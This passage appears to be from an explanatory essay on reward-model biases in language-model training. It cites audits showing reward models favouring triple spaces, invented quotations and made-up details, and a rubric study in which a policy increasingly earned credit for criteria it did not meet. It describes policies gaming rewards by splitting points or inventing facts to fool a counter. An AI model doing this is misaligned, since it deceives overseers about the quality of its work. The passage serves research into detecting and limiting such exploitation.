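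### Paths that nobody listed

A rule that blocks listed paths has no effect on the others, and some of those are hard to anticipate. Wang and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, audited the same Skywork reward model by changing responses while keeping their length the same. The reward model favored 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a strong language-model judge disliked. These included triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official, and made-up supporting details. A rule that blocked padding, flattery and unjustified confidence would have left at least the preference for triple spaces in place.

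Correcting more features leaves fewer paths open but doesn't solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues say that even when several biases are corrected, testing the trained policy can show only "no substitution within the measured panel".

A designer could instead adopt the skeptical default from the fairness literature, which blocks every path except those someone has approved. The score would then depend only on approved mediators, such as the number of useful points and whether they are correct. Triple spaces could raise the score only by affecting how the system measures those mediators.

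Training would then reward a policy for exploiting errors in the measurements. If a language model counts the useful points, a policy may learn to split one point into two or to invent a fact that the counter accepts. Something similar has already happened with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a response should meet. In another result that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with a weak language model checking the criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. In some cases the response had met only part of a criterion, and in others it had mentioned a related topic without addressing the requirement.

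A designer who relies on approved mediators should therefore keep sampling responses during training and have people or a stronger model check whether the responses contain the points they were credited for.
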